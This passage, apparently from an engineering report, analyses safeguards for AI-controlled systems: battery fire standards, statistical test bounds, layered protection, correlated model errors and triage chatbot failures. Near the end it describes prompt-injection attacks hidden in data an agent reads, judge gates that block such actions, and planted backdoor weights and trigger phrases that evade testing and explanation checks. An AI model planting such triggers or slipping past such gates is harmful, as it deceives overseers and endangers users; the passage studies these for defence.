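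Earlier, in September 2021, a sensor in the same building detected a little smoke and armed the water system. Some hose and pipe couplings then failed and sprayed water on the racks, which Vistra says damaged some of the batteries.

The plant also remained dangerous after the fire. On 18 September 2026, 20 months after the first fire, roughly 1,200 charged modules that crews had been unable to reach caught fire by themselves, and the county told residents to stay indoors for part of the day. *Moss Landing's burned battery plant is on fire — again* (Becker and Reyes-Velarde, 2026) also reports that state regulators had still not determined what caused the first fire. At the plant's average of 12 kilowatt-hours per module, the leftover modules could have held up to 14 megawatt-hours, nearly seven times the capacity of the McMicken battery.

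### What changed in the standards

The main American standard for installing such batteries is NFPA 855, from the National Fire Protection Association. Its first edition came out in late 2019, after the McMicken explosion. The 2026 edition has the strictest explosion requirements of any edition.

Earlier editions of NFPA 855 let designers choose between preventing an explosive concentration of gas and fitting panels that release the pressure of an explosion, but under the 2026 edition panels alone are no longer enough. According to Risk Logic's *NFPA 855 (2026)* (2026), gas detectors that start the ventilation must do so by 10 percent of the lower flammable limit, and the system must then keep the average concentration below 25 percent of that limit. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, notes that designers may use another method if they support it with full installation tests and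 engineering analysis.

Gas can build up to a dangerous level in one part of an enclosure even when the average concentration is low. Code Red Consultants' *Explosion Control and Prevention Updates in the 2026 Edition of NFPA 855* explains that designers must now analyse what happens if gas explodes in only part of the enclosure, and must keep gas from passing between connected enclosures. If the suppression system uses anything other than water, they must also give the local authority a study of the order in which its parts act. At McMicken, such a study might have revealed that the dampers would close just as the container needed ventilation.

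The new edition also covers active systems that stop thermal runaway from spreading, and it requires a hazard analysis at most sites, where the previous one required it at only some. Anthrathodiyil (2026), in *NFPA 855*, adds that critical safety systems need reliable backup power, without which a fan may not work at all. He also notes that many local authorities still enforce older editions.

The other large change is in fire testing. Under UL 9540A, the usual test method, engineers first forced a single battery cell into thermal runaway, then tested a module, a rack and finally a whole installation. They could stop at the first stage where the failure stayed contained. Manufacturers learned to pass at the rack stage, so the whole installation was often never burned.

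The test was also too narrow because it represented only a defect inside one cell, while leaking coolant can short many cells at once. ACP describes such single-cell defects as very rare, with estimates from one in 10 million cells to one in a billion. Products with good UL 9540A results caught fire in service, which ACP gives as the main reason for the new test. According to a proposal by the standards body CSA Group, which NFPA (2025) circulated for comment, many local authorities were already asking for larger fire tests, although the codes did not define how to run them.

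The sixth edition of UL 9540A came out on 13 March 2026, according to UL Solutions' *Installation Codes and Requirements for Energy Storage Systems (ESS)*. For most non-residential batteries, engineers now go straight from the module test to a large fire test, whatever the result of the module test. They ignite the vented gas, using a propane burner if necessary, and let most of the fuel in the enclosure burn. Other enclosures stand around it at the smallest spacing the manufacturer recommends. The design passes only if none of the surrounding enclosures goes into thermal runaway.

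According to Energy-Storage.News' *National Fire Protection Association releases NFPA 855 ESS safety standard, 2026 edition*, the burning units have all their suppression equipment switched off. For indoor batteries, however, the test also measures how well the building's sprinklers work, as Schraiber and Schwalb explain in *Understanding UL 9540A, NFPA 855 and Large-Scale Fire Testing*. They say designers of indoor sprinklers previously had little test data to work from. The 2026 edition of NFPA 855 takes effect on 1 January 2027.

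This is a better test for a battery under AI control because its result does not depend on what started the fire. Its weakness is that it requires temperature measurements but, as ACP points out, leaves most other data optional, including the heat that reaches other equipment such as transformers. NFPA 855 also calls for information about toxic emissions, so a manufacturer that records only temperatures may have to pay for more work later.

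### Containment in other machines

Some aircraft and drones carry a parachute that lowers the whole machine. A 10-kilogram drone that falls from 100 metres hits the ground at about 40 metres per second, with 8,000 joules of energy. If a parachute slows it to 5 metres per second, the energy falls to 125 joules. But a parachute that needs a 30-metre fall to open won't open in time if the drone fails at 20 metres. Parachutes also let the drone drift. In the fall from 100 metres, the drone takes 14 seconds to descend the last 70 metres under the parachute, and a wind of 8 metres per second carries it 112 metres sideways in that time, so the operator has to keep a larger area clear of people.

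A car's crash structure protects passengers by crumpling. If the front of a car collapses by 60 centimetres in a crash at 50 kilometres per hour, the passengers slow down at an average of about 16 times the acceleration of gravity. At 100 kilometres per hour, the front would have to collapse by 2.4 metres to give the same deceleration, and no ordinary car has room for that. A speed limit on the AI therefore helps prevent crashes and keeps those that still happen within what the structure can absorb.

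Chemical plants surround tanks with a wall called a *bund*, which is designed to contain spilled liquid and can often hold 110 percent of the biggest tank's contents. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005, the level gauge on a petrol tank stuck and a separate high-level switch did not work, so the tank overflowed. Petrol vapour spread beyond the bund and exploded, causing most of the damage, and the bunds later leaked.

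An *exclusion zone* keeps people away from the danger and needs no equipment on the machine. Rocket launch sites clear the sea and airspace below the flight path so that wreckage doesn't fall on anyone. This works for a launch that lasts minutes, but much less well for a delivery drone that has to reach people's homes. Walls can replace some of the distance. *Fire and Rescue NSW mandates 240-minute fire resistance for lithium-ion battery storage* (Heynes, 2026) reports a four-hour requirement for battery rooms in Australian data centres. That is longer than the runaway took to spread across two units in UL's container, but the Moss Landing fire lasted two days.

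### What containment depends on

Containment protects bystanders much better than it protects the equipment. The new fire test accepts the total loss of one enclosure, as long as the next one survives. *Global BESS failure rates declined 99% between 2018 and 2025* (Bonner, 2026) reports that no grid battery fire in EPRI's records spread beyond the site, and that 93 percent of incidents caused no injury or death. No member of the public suffered an acute injury from a fire or explosion. Indoor batteries were overrepresented among the incidents and suffered more damage on average, so EPRI recommends dividing large buildings with fire walls.

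The 99 percent fall is in failures per gigawatt-hour of installed capacity. If capacity grows a hundredfold over the same period, the number of fires each year stays the same. "No acute injury" also does not cover harm that develops slowly. Bonner also reports that NextEra Energy agreed to suspend two batteries on Long Island because the suppression agent used in a 2023 incident may have contaminated water.

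Containment also depends on being able to calculate the worst case. For a battery, the calculation starts with the energy and material inside, as it did for the steel box around the 787's battery. The owner of a large plant can reduce the worst case by dividing the batteries among separate containers. If the 1,200 megawatt-hours at Moss Landing had been split evenly among 300 containers, a fire confined to one would have involved 4 megawatt-hours.

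An AI controller can undermine that calculation. The large fire test starts with one burning enclosure, which is reasonable if fires come from leaks and defective cells, since these rarely affect two containers in the same hour. But a network that controls all 300 containers could overcharge many of them at once. A container between two burning ones would receive heat from both sides, and the test gives no evidence that it would survive. The operator could test this by burning several enclosures together, but that would be very expensive. Keeping an independent voltage switch on every rack is cheaper, and it would stop one bad command from starting fires across the site.

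## Estimate the risk that remains

Every safeguard can fail, so some risk remains however many a system has. To estimate it, engineers need to know how often the opaque component produces a dangerous output and how often the safeguards miss one. Testing can measure some of these rates, but only down to a certain level.

### What failure-free tests show

If a component fails in a fraction *p* of trials, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the rule that also gave the bounds for the Utah prescriptions. A component that passes 3,000 trials therefore fails less than once in 1,000, with 95 percent confidence. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) derives the rule for self-driving cars and shows that 99.99 percent confidence replaces the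 3 with 9.2. If the component fails once, engineers need about 4,700 trials in total, with no second failure, to support the 1-in-1,000 claim at 95 percent confidence.

The rule holds only if the trials represent real use. A month of testing the battery network in summer, for example, provides no evidence about how it handles frozen cells. Bloomfield and Rushby add that engineers must pick trials at random from the conditions the system will meet, judge every result correctly, and rule out slow changes such as data building up in memory. The battery network sends 86,400 commands a day, but these amount to far fewer independent trials because the cells and the weather barely change from one second to the next.

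Aircraft makers aim for fewer than one of the most dangerous failures per billion flight hours, so that none is likely in the working life of all aircraft of one type. The 3/*n* rule would require a test of 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby accept weaker evidence, which gives only even odds that the next billion hours will also be free of failures, but collecting it still takes about 115,000 years. Even 1,000 copies running at once would need more than a century. A simulator can run faster than real time, but the claim then depends on how faithfully it reproduces rare conditions.

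Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how many test images it would take to prove directly that a car's perception system is safe enough. They started from one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres in Germany and one test image every 10 metres, which makes 25 billion images per accident. The 3/*n* rule triples that number. Requiring the car to be ten times safer than a human driver multiplies it by ten, and allowing perception errors to cause only half of the accidents doubles it. The result, in their most favourable case, is 1.5 trillion images. At five minutes of human work per image, labelling them would cost about a third of Germany's annual economic output. Another network could label the images much more cheaply, but its mistakes would then become part of the test.

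Engineers of conventional software avoid this problem because they don't rely on tests alone. Suppose they have studied a system's design and are 95 percent confident that it has no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby report that *n* hours without a failure then make another 10*n* hours without one likely. If a new system will run for 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of tests without a failure are enough to put it into service, and each year without a failure supports running it for the next. The developers of a simple guard can use this method, but the developers of a neural network can't, because nobody can study its design in this way.

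### Estimating failures that no test has seen

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a way to estimate the probability of rare failures without waiting for them to happen. A public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer then takes an image that the network classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, for example with added glare or noise. For each copy, a program records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer.

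If these scores follow a bell curve, the program can calculate how often a score would be high enough to cause an error, even if no score in the sample was that high. Suppose the scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a score of 0.50 or more causes an error. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so a score would reach it about once in a billion times. The program repeats this calculation for many images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

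The weak point is the assumption that the scores fit a bell curve. The program tests this and can rescale the scores if they don't fit, but a few thousand scores show the curve's shape only near its middle. The estimate of one in a billion depends on the far end, where the sample has no scores. Levy and Perl cite a check on a language model in which the method estimated an error rate of 5.56 percent and the true rate was 5.39 percent. That is a good result for common errors, but the difference is far larger than one in a billion.

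The margin for sampling error is another difficulty, because Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that works for any distribution but is very conservative. With 99 percent confidence, a margin of one in a billion requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ images. Even a margin of one in 1,000 requires 2.3 million, whereas simple counting would need about 4,600 trials without a failure. Levy and Perl say developers can calculate the sample size in advance, but do not give it for their own example, an emergency braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion hours. They also report no measurements for that system.

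The method also starts only from images the network already classifies correctly, and does not cover inputs outside the agreed range. It therefore measures how well the network tolerates small disturbances, and does not count a pedestrian whom the network misses in perfect conditions. The framework's contribution is mainly procedural, in that the authority has to state an acceptable failure rate before anyone measures the network, and an outside body can repeat the measurement after every update without access to the weights.

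### Multiplying the layers

With safeguards in place, engineers can estimate the remaining risk without having to prove that the network almost never fails. *Layer of protection analysis*, a method from the chemical industry, starts with the frequency of a dangerous event and multiplies it by each safeguard's probability of failure on demand. The last factor is usually the chance that somebody is close enough to get hurt.

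The table applies the method to the battery controller. All the figures are illustrative.

| Step | Assumed figure | Frequency after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Network sends a dangerous command | Once a year | 1 per year |
| Software limit fails to block it | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 years |
| Hardware trip fails to disconnect the rack | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 years |
| Containment fails | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 years |
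| People are nearby | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 years |

The chance that the container hurts someone is therefore about 1 in 100,000 per year. The software limit is only a few lines of code, but it gets little credit because it runs on an ordinary control computer. IEC 61511 allows at most a tenfold risk reduction for a safeguard in such a system.

Suppose the company wanted to reach the same result without safeguards. With people nearby a tenth of the time, the network could send at most one dangerous command every 10,000 years. Showing this would take 30,000 container-years of operation without a dangerous command. With the safeguards, the company only has to show that the network sends fewer than one a year, which takes three container-years. Thirty containers could complete that in about five weeks, although they would have to run longer to include a winter. The company should also count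 the dangerous commands that the safeguards block, and restart the count whenever it retrains the network.

Tests can support some of the other figures too. Technicians can feed a false high-voltage signal to the hardware trip and see whether it disconnects the rack. About 300 successes in a row support a failure rate of 1 in 100.

**The figure for containment is harder to support.** By the 3/*n* rule, a figure of 1 in 10 would require 30 successful fire tests, and nobody runs that many for one design. A single successful test shows with 95 percent confidence only that the failure probability is below 95 percent. The case for containment therefore depends on physical calculations of heat, gas and pressure, and on how severe the single test was.

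The analyst also needs the chance that people are nearby during an accident, which a record of ordinary working hours does not provide. There may be nobody near a container for 90 percent of the year, but people come when there is a fire. The people hurt in the McMicken explosion had come because of the smoke. If responders are close to the container in half of all accidents, the risk is five times the figure in the table.

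Each figure in the table should likewise describe how often a safeguard fails when everything before it has already failed. If cold nights make both the network err and the contactor stick, the contactor's average failure rate over the year is the wrong figure to use.

### When safeguards share a part

Now suppose that the software limit and the hardware trip read the same voltage sensor, which fails on 1 demand in 100. When it fails, neither safeguard detects the overcharging. When it works, both safeguards fail together once in 1,000 demands, as before. The chance that both fail is

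0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.011.

Without the shared sensor it was 0.001, so the risk is about eleven times as high, or 1 in 9,100 per container per year. For a company with 1,000 containers, the expected time between accidents that hurt someone falls from 100 years to about nine.

Improving the safeguards would hardly help. A hardware trip that is ten times more reliable would reduce the new risk by only 8 percent, because the shared sensor now causes most of the failures. Giving each safeguard its own sensor is far more effective. If the two sensors fail independently, the risk falls to 2.2 times the original figure. It stays above that figure because the original calculation left out sensor failures. If a tenth of the sensor failures still affect both, perhaps because a technician calibrated them against the same faulty instrument, the risk is about three times the original.

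The risk is even higher if the network also reads the shared sensor. A sensor stuck at a low voltage can then cause the dangerous command and keep both safeguards from detecting it, so only containment and the absence of people can prevent an injury. If this happens once in 20 years, this path alone adds a risk of 1 in 2,000 per year, fifty times the original estimate. The multiplication in the table would miss this path because it treats the network's mistake and the safeguards' failures as independent events.

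Duplicate equipment has the same weakness on a larger scale. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) gives the example of the 2003 blackout in North America, in which backup systems failed in the same way as the primary systems because the two were too similar.

### A guard that may have no faults at all

Even two safeguards with no shared parts may fail together, because some demands are hard for any system. Suppose 1 percent of demands are hard, and each safeguard fails on a tenth of the hard ones and never on the others. Each safeguard then fails once in 1,000 demands. Multiplying these rates gives a joint failure once in a million demands, but the safeguards fail together on a hundredth of the hard demands, which is once in 10,000 demands overall.

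*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a case in which engineers can multiply probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. One contains about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults. The other is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults.

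Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Littlewood and Rushby use a different kind of probability for each. For A, they use *p*_A, the chance that it fails on a given demand. For B, they use *p*_B, the chance that it contains any fault that could ever make it fail dangerously. They then show that

probability that both fail on a demand ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B.

The proof starts from the fact that if B has no faults, it handles every demand correctly, so the plant is in danger only if A fails and B has a fault. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about a faulty B, that it fails every time A does. The probability of danger is then at most the probability that A fails and B has a fault. Whether B has a fault is the same for every demand, so knowing that it has one doesn't make the current demand more likely to be a hard one for A. We can therefore multiply the two probabilities.

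Hard demands no longer matter because the calculation assumes that a faulty B catches none of A's failures. This makes the bound pessimistic, since a real guard with a small fault would still catch most of them.

Littlewood and Rushby give an example in which A fails once in 1,000 demands and the assessors see a 1 in 100 chance that B has a fault. The product is 1 in 100,000. They add another 1 in 100,000 for problems that would defeat both systems, such as a misunderstanding of what the plant needs, for a total of about 2 in 100,000. The general formula is

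*C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*_A × *p*_B,

where *C* is the probability of such a common problem. If *p*_A and *p*_B were both 1 in 10,000, their product would be only 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be slightly more than 1 in 100,000 because of *C*. Further work on either system would then be almost useless unless the engineers could also reduce their doubts about what the two have in common.

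The value of *p*_B expresses a belief about whether the guard has a fault. If 1,000 machines have the same guard, a *p*_B of 1 in 100 means there is a 1 in 100 chance that all the guards have the same fault, and otherwise all are sound. If they do have the fault, the formula assumes that the guard gives no protection, so the fleet is only as safe as system A. A fleet owner who could not tolerate that outcome needs a smaller *p*_B or a further safeguard of a different design.

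### What the guard must be like

The result suits an opaque component because A can be a neural network. Its developers need only a modest failure rate, which they can test. For a guard that watches a network continuously, Littlewood and Rushby replace *p*_A with the rate at which the network breaks a safety rule. Suppose a drone's network steers it toward leaving its permitted airspace ten times a year, and the guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fault. The drone then leaves that airspace at a rate of at most once in 100 years, plus the rate due to failures in parts that the network and the guard share, such as a position sensor.

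B must be simple enough for a claim of no faults to be believable, and the evidence must come from analysis, preferably including a computer-checked mathematical proof. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of *p*_B between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible. If B fails even once in testing, the claim no longer holds, and the engineers must replace B completely rather than repair it and keep the old figure. For assessors who find a claim of perfection too strong, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* to a "quasi-perfect" guard, whose failure probability is too small to matter in practice.

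The calculation also leaves out worn or broken hardware. A contactor can weld shut even if its design has no fault. For the battery's hardware trip, engineers therefore have to add the probability that the physical parts fail, which they can measure through regular tests.

A guard that works as specified can still enforce the wrong rule. In May 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled and rolled violently. A monitor on board treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, so it reset part of the electronics, which blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, but a real emergency could also trigger the rule its designers had chosen for detecting faulty electronics.

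Littlewood and Rushby conclude that how well a rule matches real danger is a question of reliability, because the match may be good in one situation and poor in another. The success of a guard that uses a neural network to find pedestrians also varies from scene to scene, so nobody can claim that the guard has no faults. The engineers again have to find out how often it fails in the same scenes as the system it guards.

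The estimate should also include false alarms, which Littlewood and Rushby account for by adding the rate of unnecessary interventions multiplied by the harm each one causes. This added risk is usually small if the intervention stops a battery from charging, but it could outweigh the monitor's benefit if an aircraft's instruments go blank during a stall.

### Running several models and comparing them

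When no simple guard is enough, designers may run several different models and compare their answers. The argument for this would be strong if the models failed independently. To show that two independent networks fail together on fewer than one in a million images, engineers could show that each fails on fewer than about one in 1,000. This takes about 7,400 images in total by Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, compared with 3 million for testing the pair directly.

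The evidence is against networks failing independently. Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks to recognise small images and varied the training data, the network design and the starting weights. The errors of even the most different networks had a correlation of about 0.6, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always fail on the same images. Special training could reduce the correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks data from different simulated sensors worked better, though not well enough to justify the smaller test.

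The correlation, ρ, determines how often two models fail together. If both have the error rate *p*, the share of one model's errors that the other also makes is *p* + ρ(1 − *p*). For an error rate of 1 percent, this gives:

| Correlation | Share of errors that the second model also makes | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.26 | 27% | 1 in 370 |
| 0.36 | 37% | 1 in 270 |
| 0.60 | 60% | 1 in 170 |

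The two middle values come from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), which had 15 language models judge whether statements were true and read the judgements from the models' internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But both models in a pair accepted the same false statement at similar rates, 9.8 percent of the time within families and 8.9 percent across them. With another way of reading the activity, the pairs from different families did slightly worse. Those models were wrong often enough that their individual accuracy mattered as much as the correlation. When errors are rare, as they should be in a safety system, the correlation matters much more, because the chance that both models are wrong is then close to ρ × *p*.

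Better models may not solve the problem of correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are substantially more correlated for accurate models and for models from the same developer. Accurate models may share more errors because they get the easy cases right and fail mostly on cases that are hard for every model.

Adding more models also has a limit. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave a mathematics test to 67 language models from 21 providers. Every model was wrong on 17 of the 330 questions (5.2 percent), so voting could not have produced the right answer to them. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2 percent, so an engineer who measures only pairs can underestimate how often all the models fail together. Seventeen questions is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would also make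 every model look wrong, but the rate is far higher than independent errors would produce.

A majority vote can even be worse than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3 percent of the questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5 percent. Models that failed on the same question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

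### Does diversity help at all?

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran a million inputs through the 48 programs that passed a first screening. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

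Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have fallen below one.

Much of the gain came from outvoting one bad program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the programs would have averaged about 173 failures each. The vote was much less useful against a mistake that many programs shared. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, these programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than necessary. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times. Voting among different programs therefore protects well against one program's unusual mistake, but poorly against a misunderstanding that the task encourages.

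The benefit also depends on what the system does when the models disagree. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) describes a street scene with a person, a bicycle and a dog. Two detectors both find the person and one finds the bicycle, but neither finds the dog, so no rule for combining their outputs will make the car react to it. If the car reacts only when both detectors agree, it won't react to the bicycle. Reacting to either detector would let it avoid the bicycle, but it would also brake for every false alarm from both.

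It usually makes sense to let any one model stop a dangerous action, provided that stopping is safe. For example, the battery could charge only while every model agrees that charging is safe. Engineers can then treat the second model as one more layer in the analysis, but they must use the probability that it misses an error made by the first model, rather than its overall error rate. With the correlations in the table, a second model that is wrong 1 percent of the time misses between 27 and 60 percent of the first model's errors, so it reduces the risk by a factor of about 1.7 to 3.7.

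To claim more, engineers have to test the models together and count the cases in which all of them fail. The 3/*n* rule applies to these joint failures, so 3,000 representative trials without a joint failure support a claim that the group fails together in no more than 1 in 1,000 cases. Gorbett and colleagues also offer a check that doesn't require the right answers. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that it is larger, they must share an error. An operator can count such contradictions during normal use. The count can prove that a claimed rate of joint failures is too low, but it can't prove that the actual rate is low enough, because two models that consistently make the same mistake never contradict themselves.

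The battery example supports Bloomfield and Rushby's layered design, in which the safety claim depends on a conventional backup and diverse models only reduce how often the backup has to act. When the software limit and the hardware trip share a sensor, a second network would reduce the risk from 1 in 9,100 per year to between 1 in 15,000 and 1 in 34,000. A second voltage sensor would reduce it to between 1 in 33,000 and 1 in 46,000, cost much less, and be easier to test. If the second network also read the faulty sensor, it might not reduce the risk at all.

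## Recognise hazards that external safeguards cannot catch

A second voltage sensor protects the battery because it can detect overcharging before anything burns. External safeguards work only if the danger produces a sign that an instrument can measure, and enough time remains to act on the reading. When a neural network overlooks a tumour in an X-ray, neither condition is met. Its output, "nothing suspicious", is correct for almost every other patient, so no limit or interlock can detect the error. The mistake may not be discovered until a doctor finds the cancer a year later.

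The same difficulty arises wherever a component's output is a judgement that people act on.

### Plausible mistakes in medicine

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written cases, each in 16 variants. The tool chose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Those 64 responses covered only two illnesses, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the errors. In 128 responses to textbook emergencies such as strokes, the tool never underrated the urgency.

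The error rate depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same emergency cases to six other models. With the original wording, the models underrated the urgency in 8 of 48 responses, or 17 percent. When the models could answer in free text, the error rate rose to 50 percent, but every answer counted as an error still recommended seeing a doctor the same day.

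However often chatbots underrate emergencies, an external safeguard has little information for detecting the error. "See a doctor within 48 hours" is good advice for many patients, so a program that checks only the answer can't tell when it is wrong. The model's confidence doesn't help either. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6 percent of answers, including all 23 in which they underrated an emergency. A rule that sent low-confidence answers to a doctor would not have caught any of those 23 errors.

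The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found no study that reported a serious adverse event attributable to AI triage, although the tools underrated the urgency of 2 to 17 percent of cases.

Some failures become visible only in the records of many patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a sepsis warning model that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. An evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays then found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that 88 percent of its alerts were false. Doctors could not work out these rates because they saw one alert at a time.

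### Advice to plant operators

An operator in a chemical plant may ask a language model how to respond to an alarm. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing such advice, gives the example of a reactor that is losing its cooling. A model can diagnose the fault correctly and still recommend an action that breaks a procedure, relies on a suspect flow sensor, or comes too late.

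ADMITBench therefore judges the proposed action separately from the diagnosis. Each recommendation has to pass five gates:

1. The record of the proposed action is complete and valid.
2. The evidence is current and consistent with the state of the plant.
3. The recommendation addresses the relevant hazard or passes the decision to someone else.
4. The action follows procedure and stays within the model's authority.
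5. A simulation or a set of rules predicts no unacceptable physical consequences over a fixed period.

An action that fails any gate gets no overall score. For other actions, ADMITBench calculates a weighted average in which physical consequences count for 30 percent. Without the gates, an action that would burst the reactor but was otherwise perfect could score 70 out of 100.

The gates also depend on the model's authority, which has three levels. An advisory model may only explain, recommend checks and suggest escalating a problem. A supervised model may propose corrections for a person to approve, and a model with constrained autonomy may propose actions within set limits. "Verify", "hold" and "escalate" count as correct answers when the evidence is poor or the model lacks authority, so a model with an incomplete diagnosis can pass by recommending caution.

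The first release of ADMITBench covers two processes, a stirred reactor and a distillation column, and Misra and colleagues report no scores for any model. ADMITBench therefore describes a kind of failure without measuring how common that failure is. Its design still shows how software can check part of a judgement, for example by comparing an action with the limits of the model's authority or by predicting a temperature with a simulator. But people write the rules and choose which consequences to simulate, so advice that is wrong in a way they did not foresee can pass all five gates.

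### What it costs to block an agent's actions

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) examines gates that check each action of an AI agent, such as sending an email or transferring money, before it happens. Some rules need no judgement. For example, a program can add up the day's transfers to each recipient and block any transfer that would take the total over a cap. Ray proves that a gate can enforce such a rule without ever blocking a permitted action. A ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients is harder to enforce, because something has to judge whether each email contains personal information. Another language model usually does this, and it makes mistakes too.

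The judge gives each action a risk score, and the gate blocks actions that score above a threshold. As with the fog detector, a lower threshold misses fewer hazardous actions but raises more false alarms. The information a judge uses determines the lowest false alarm rate possible for any given miss rate, and combining several judges that use the same information cannot lower it further.

Ray measured this trade-off with a small language model as the agent, in scenarios where attackers had hidden instructions in the data the agent read. The strict gate used a judge with 3 billion weights, and the lenient gate used one with 7 billion. Each column covers 949 runs.

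| | No gate | Strict gate | Lenient gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's calls blocked | None | 78% | 12% |
| Successful attacks | 45 (4.7%) | 4 (0.4%) | 30 (3.2%) |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The strict gate prevented 41 attacks, but the agent completed about 70 fewer tasks. That is worthwhile if a successful attack would empty a bank account, but not if it would only send an unwanted email. The lenient gate barely affected the agent's work, but the fall in attacks could have been due to chance.

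Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next. When Ray compared the same 389 tasks with and without the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it, but 5 succeeded only with it. Engineers therefore have to test the agent and the gate together.

In a separate experiment, Ray set thresholds to guarantee a maximum rate of missed violations. With a limit of 10 percent, one judge wrongly blocked 78 percent of harmless requests. (The 78 percent in the table is a separate figure that counts all blocked calls.) With a limit of 5 percent, the gate blocked everything, whichever of the 23 judges it used.

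The small sample explains part of this result. The experiment used about half of its 35 dangerous requests to set the threshold. Even if a judge catches all 17 requests in that half, the method cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1 in 18, or 5.6 percent. More examples would remove this limit, but they would not help a judge that gives dangerous and harmless requests similar scores.

Better information can help a judge model recognise unauthorised actions. Ray also paired actions that were identical except for whether the instruction came from the user or from untrusted data, so the action alone could not show which was unauthorised. When its input included the source of the instruction, a judge with 7 billion weights gave the unauthorised action the higher risk score in about 97 percent of pairs, compared with 56 percent for a judge with 3 billion.

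These models were small, and stronger judges should do better. But in triage or tumour detection, the judge lacks the correct diagnosis, and a judge that could reliably supply it could replace the component.

### Is an explanation necessary?

The case for requiring an explanation is stronger when nobody can check an answer from outside. The National Academies describe a network that distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. It could do well on test photographs in which bears also tended to stand in snow. Engineers who can see which parts of an image determine the answer can predict, without testing, that the network will fail on a dog in the snow. They can also correct the fault by adding training photographs that break the link between bears and snow. The University of York's guidance on explainability notes that correcting an error may require knowing why the algorithm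 made it.

Explanations also matter for accountability, apart from any legal duty to provide them. Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) warns that clinicians could be exposed to liability when AI influences their decisions. A doctor who has to justify a harmful decision is in a weak position if nobody can say what the AI's advice was based on.

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, turn the worry about hidden correlations into a theorem. Take a sound model that gives each input *x* a score *s*(*x*). Now build a compromised model with the score

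*s*′(*x*) = *s*(*x*) + *W* × *v*(*x*),

where *v* is a feature, such as a rare word, that is zero in every test example, and *W* is a large weight. The two models give identical answers in testing, so they have the same accuracy, the same calibration and the same result on any other measure of their answers. When *v* appears in real use, the compromised model goes wrong. In a demonstration, the test results matched exactly, but the accuracy in use was 82 percent for the sound model and 41 percent for the compromised one. To tell them apart beforehand, someone has to look inside and find *W*.

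Shakhovska and colleagues also planted a shortcut in a classifier that predicts which Telegram messages people will forward widely. Adding the planted cue to other messages made the classifier misclassify 88 percent of them, up from 28 percent. Its measured accuracy still rose from 73 to 89 percent, because the shortcut made the test easier. Only a measure of how far the model's reliance on different words had drifted gave any warning, rising from 0.10 to 0.18.

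The experiments support the theorem better than they support the proposed remedy. In another experiment on the same messages, Shakhovska and colleagues accepted a drift of up to 0.20, a limit the compromised classifier would have met. They also planted a trigger phrase in a language model, and the attack then worked nearly every time. Their explanation check missed the trigger because they ran it on inputs that did not contain the phrase.

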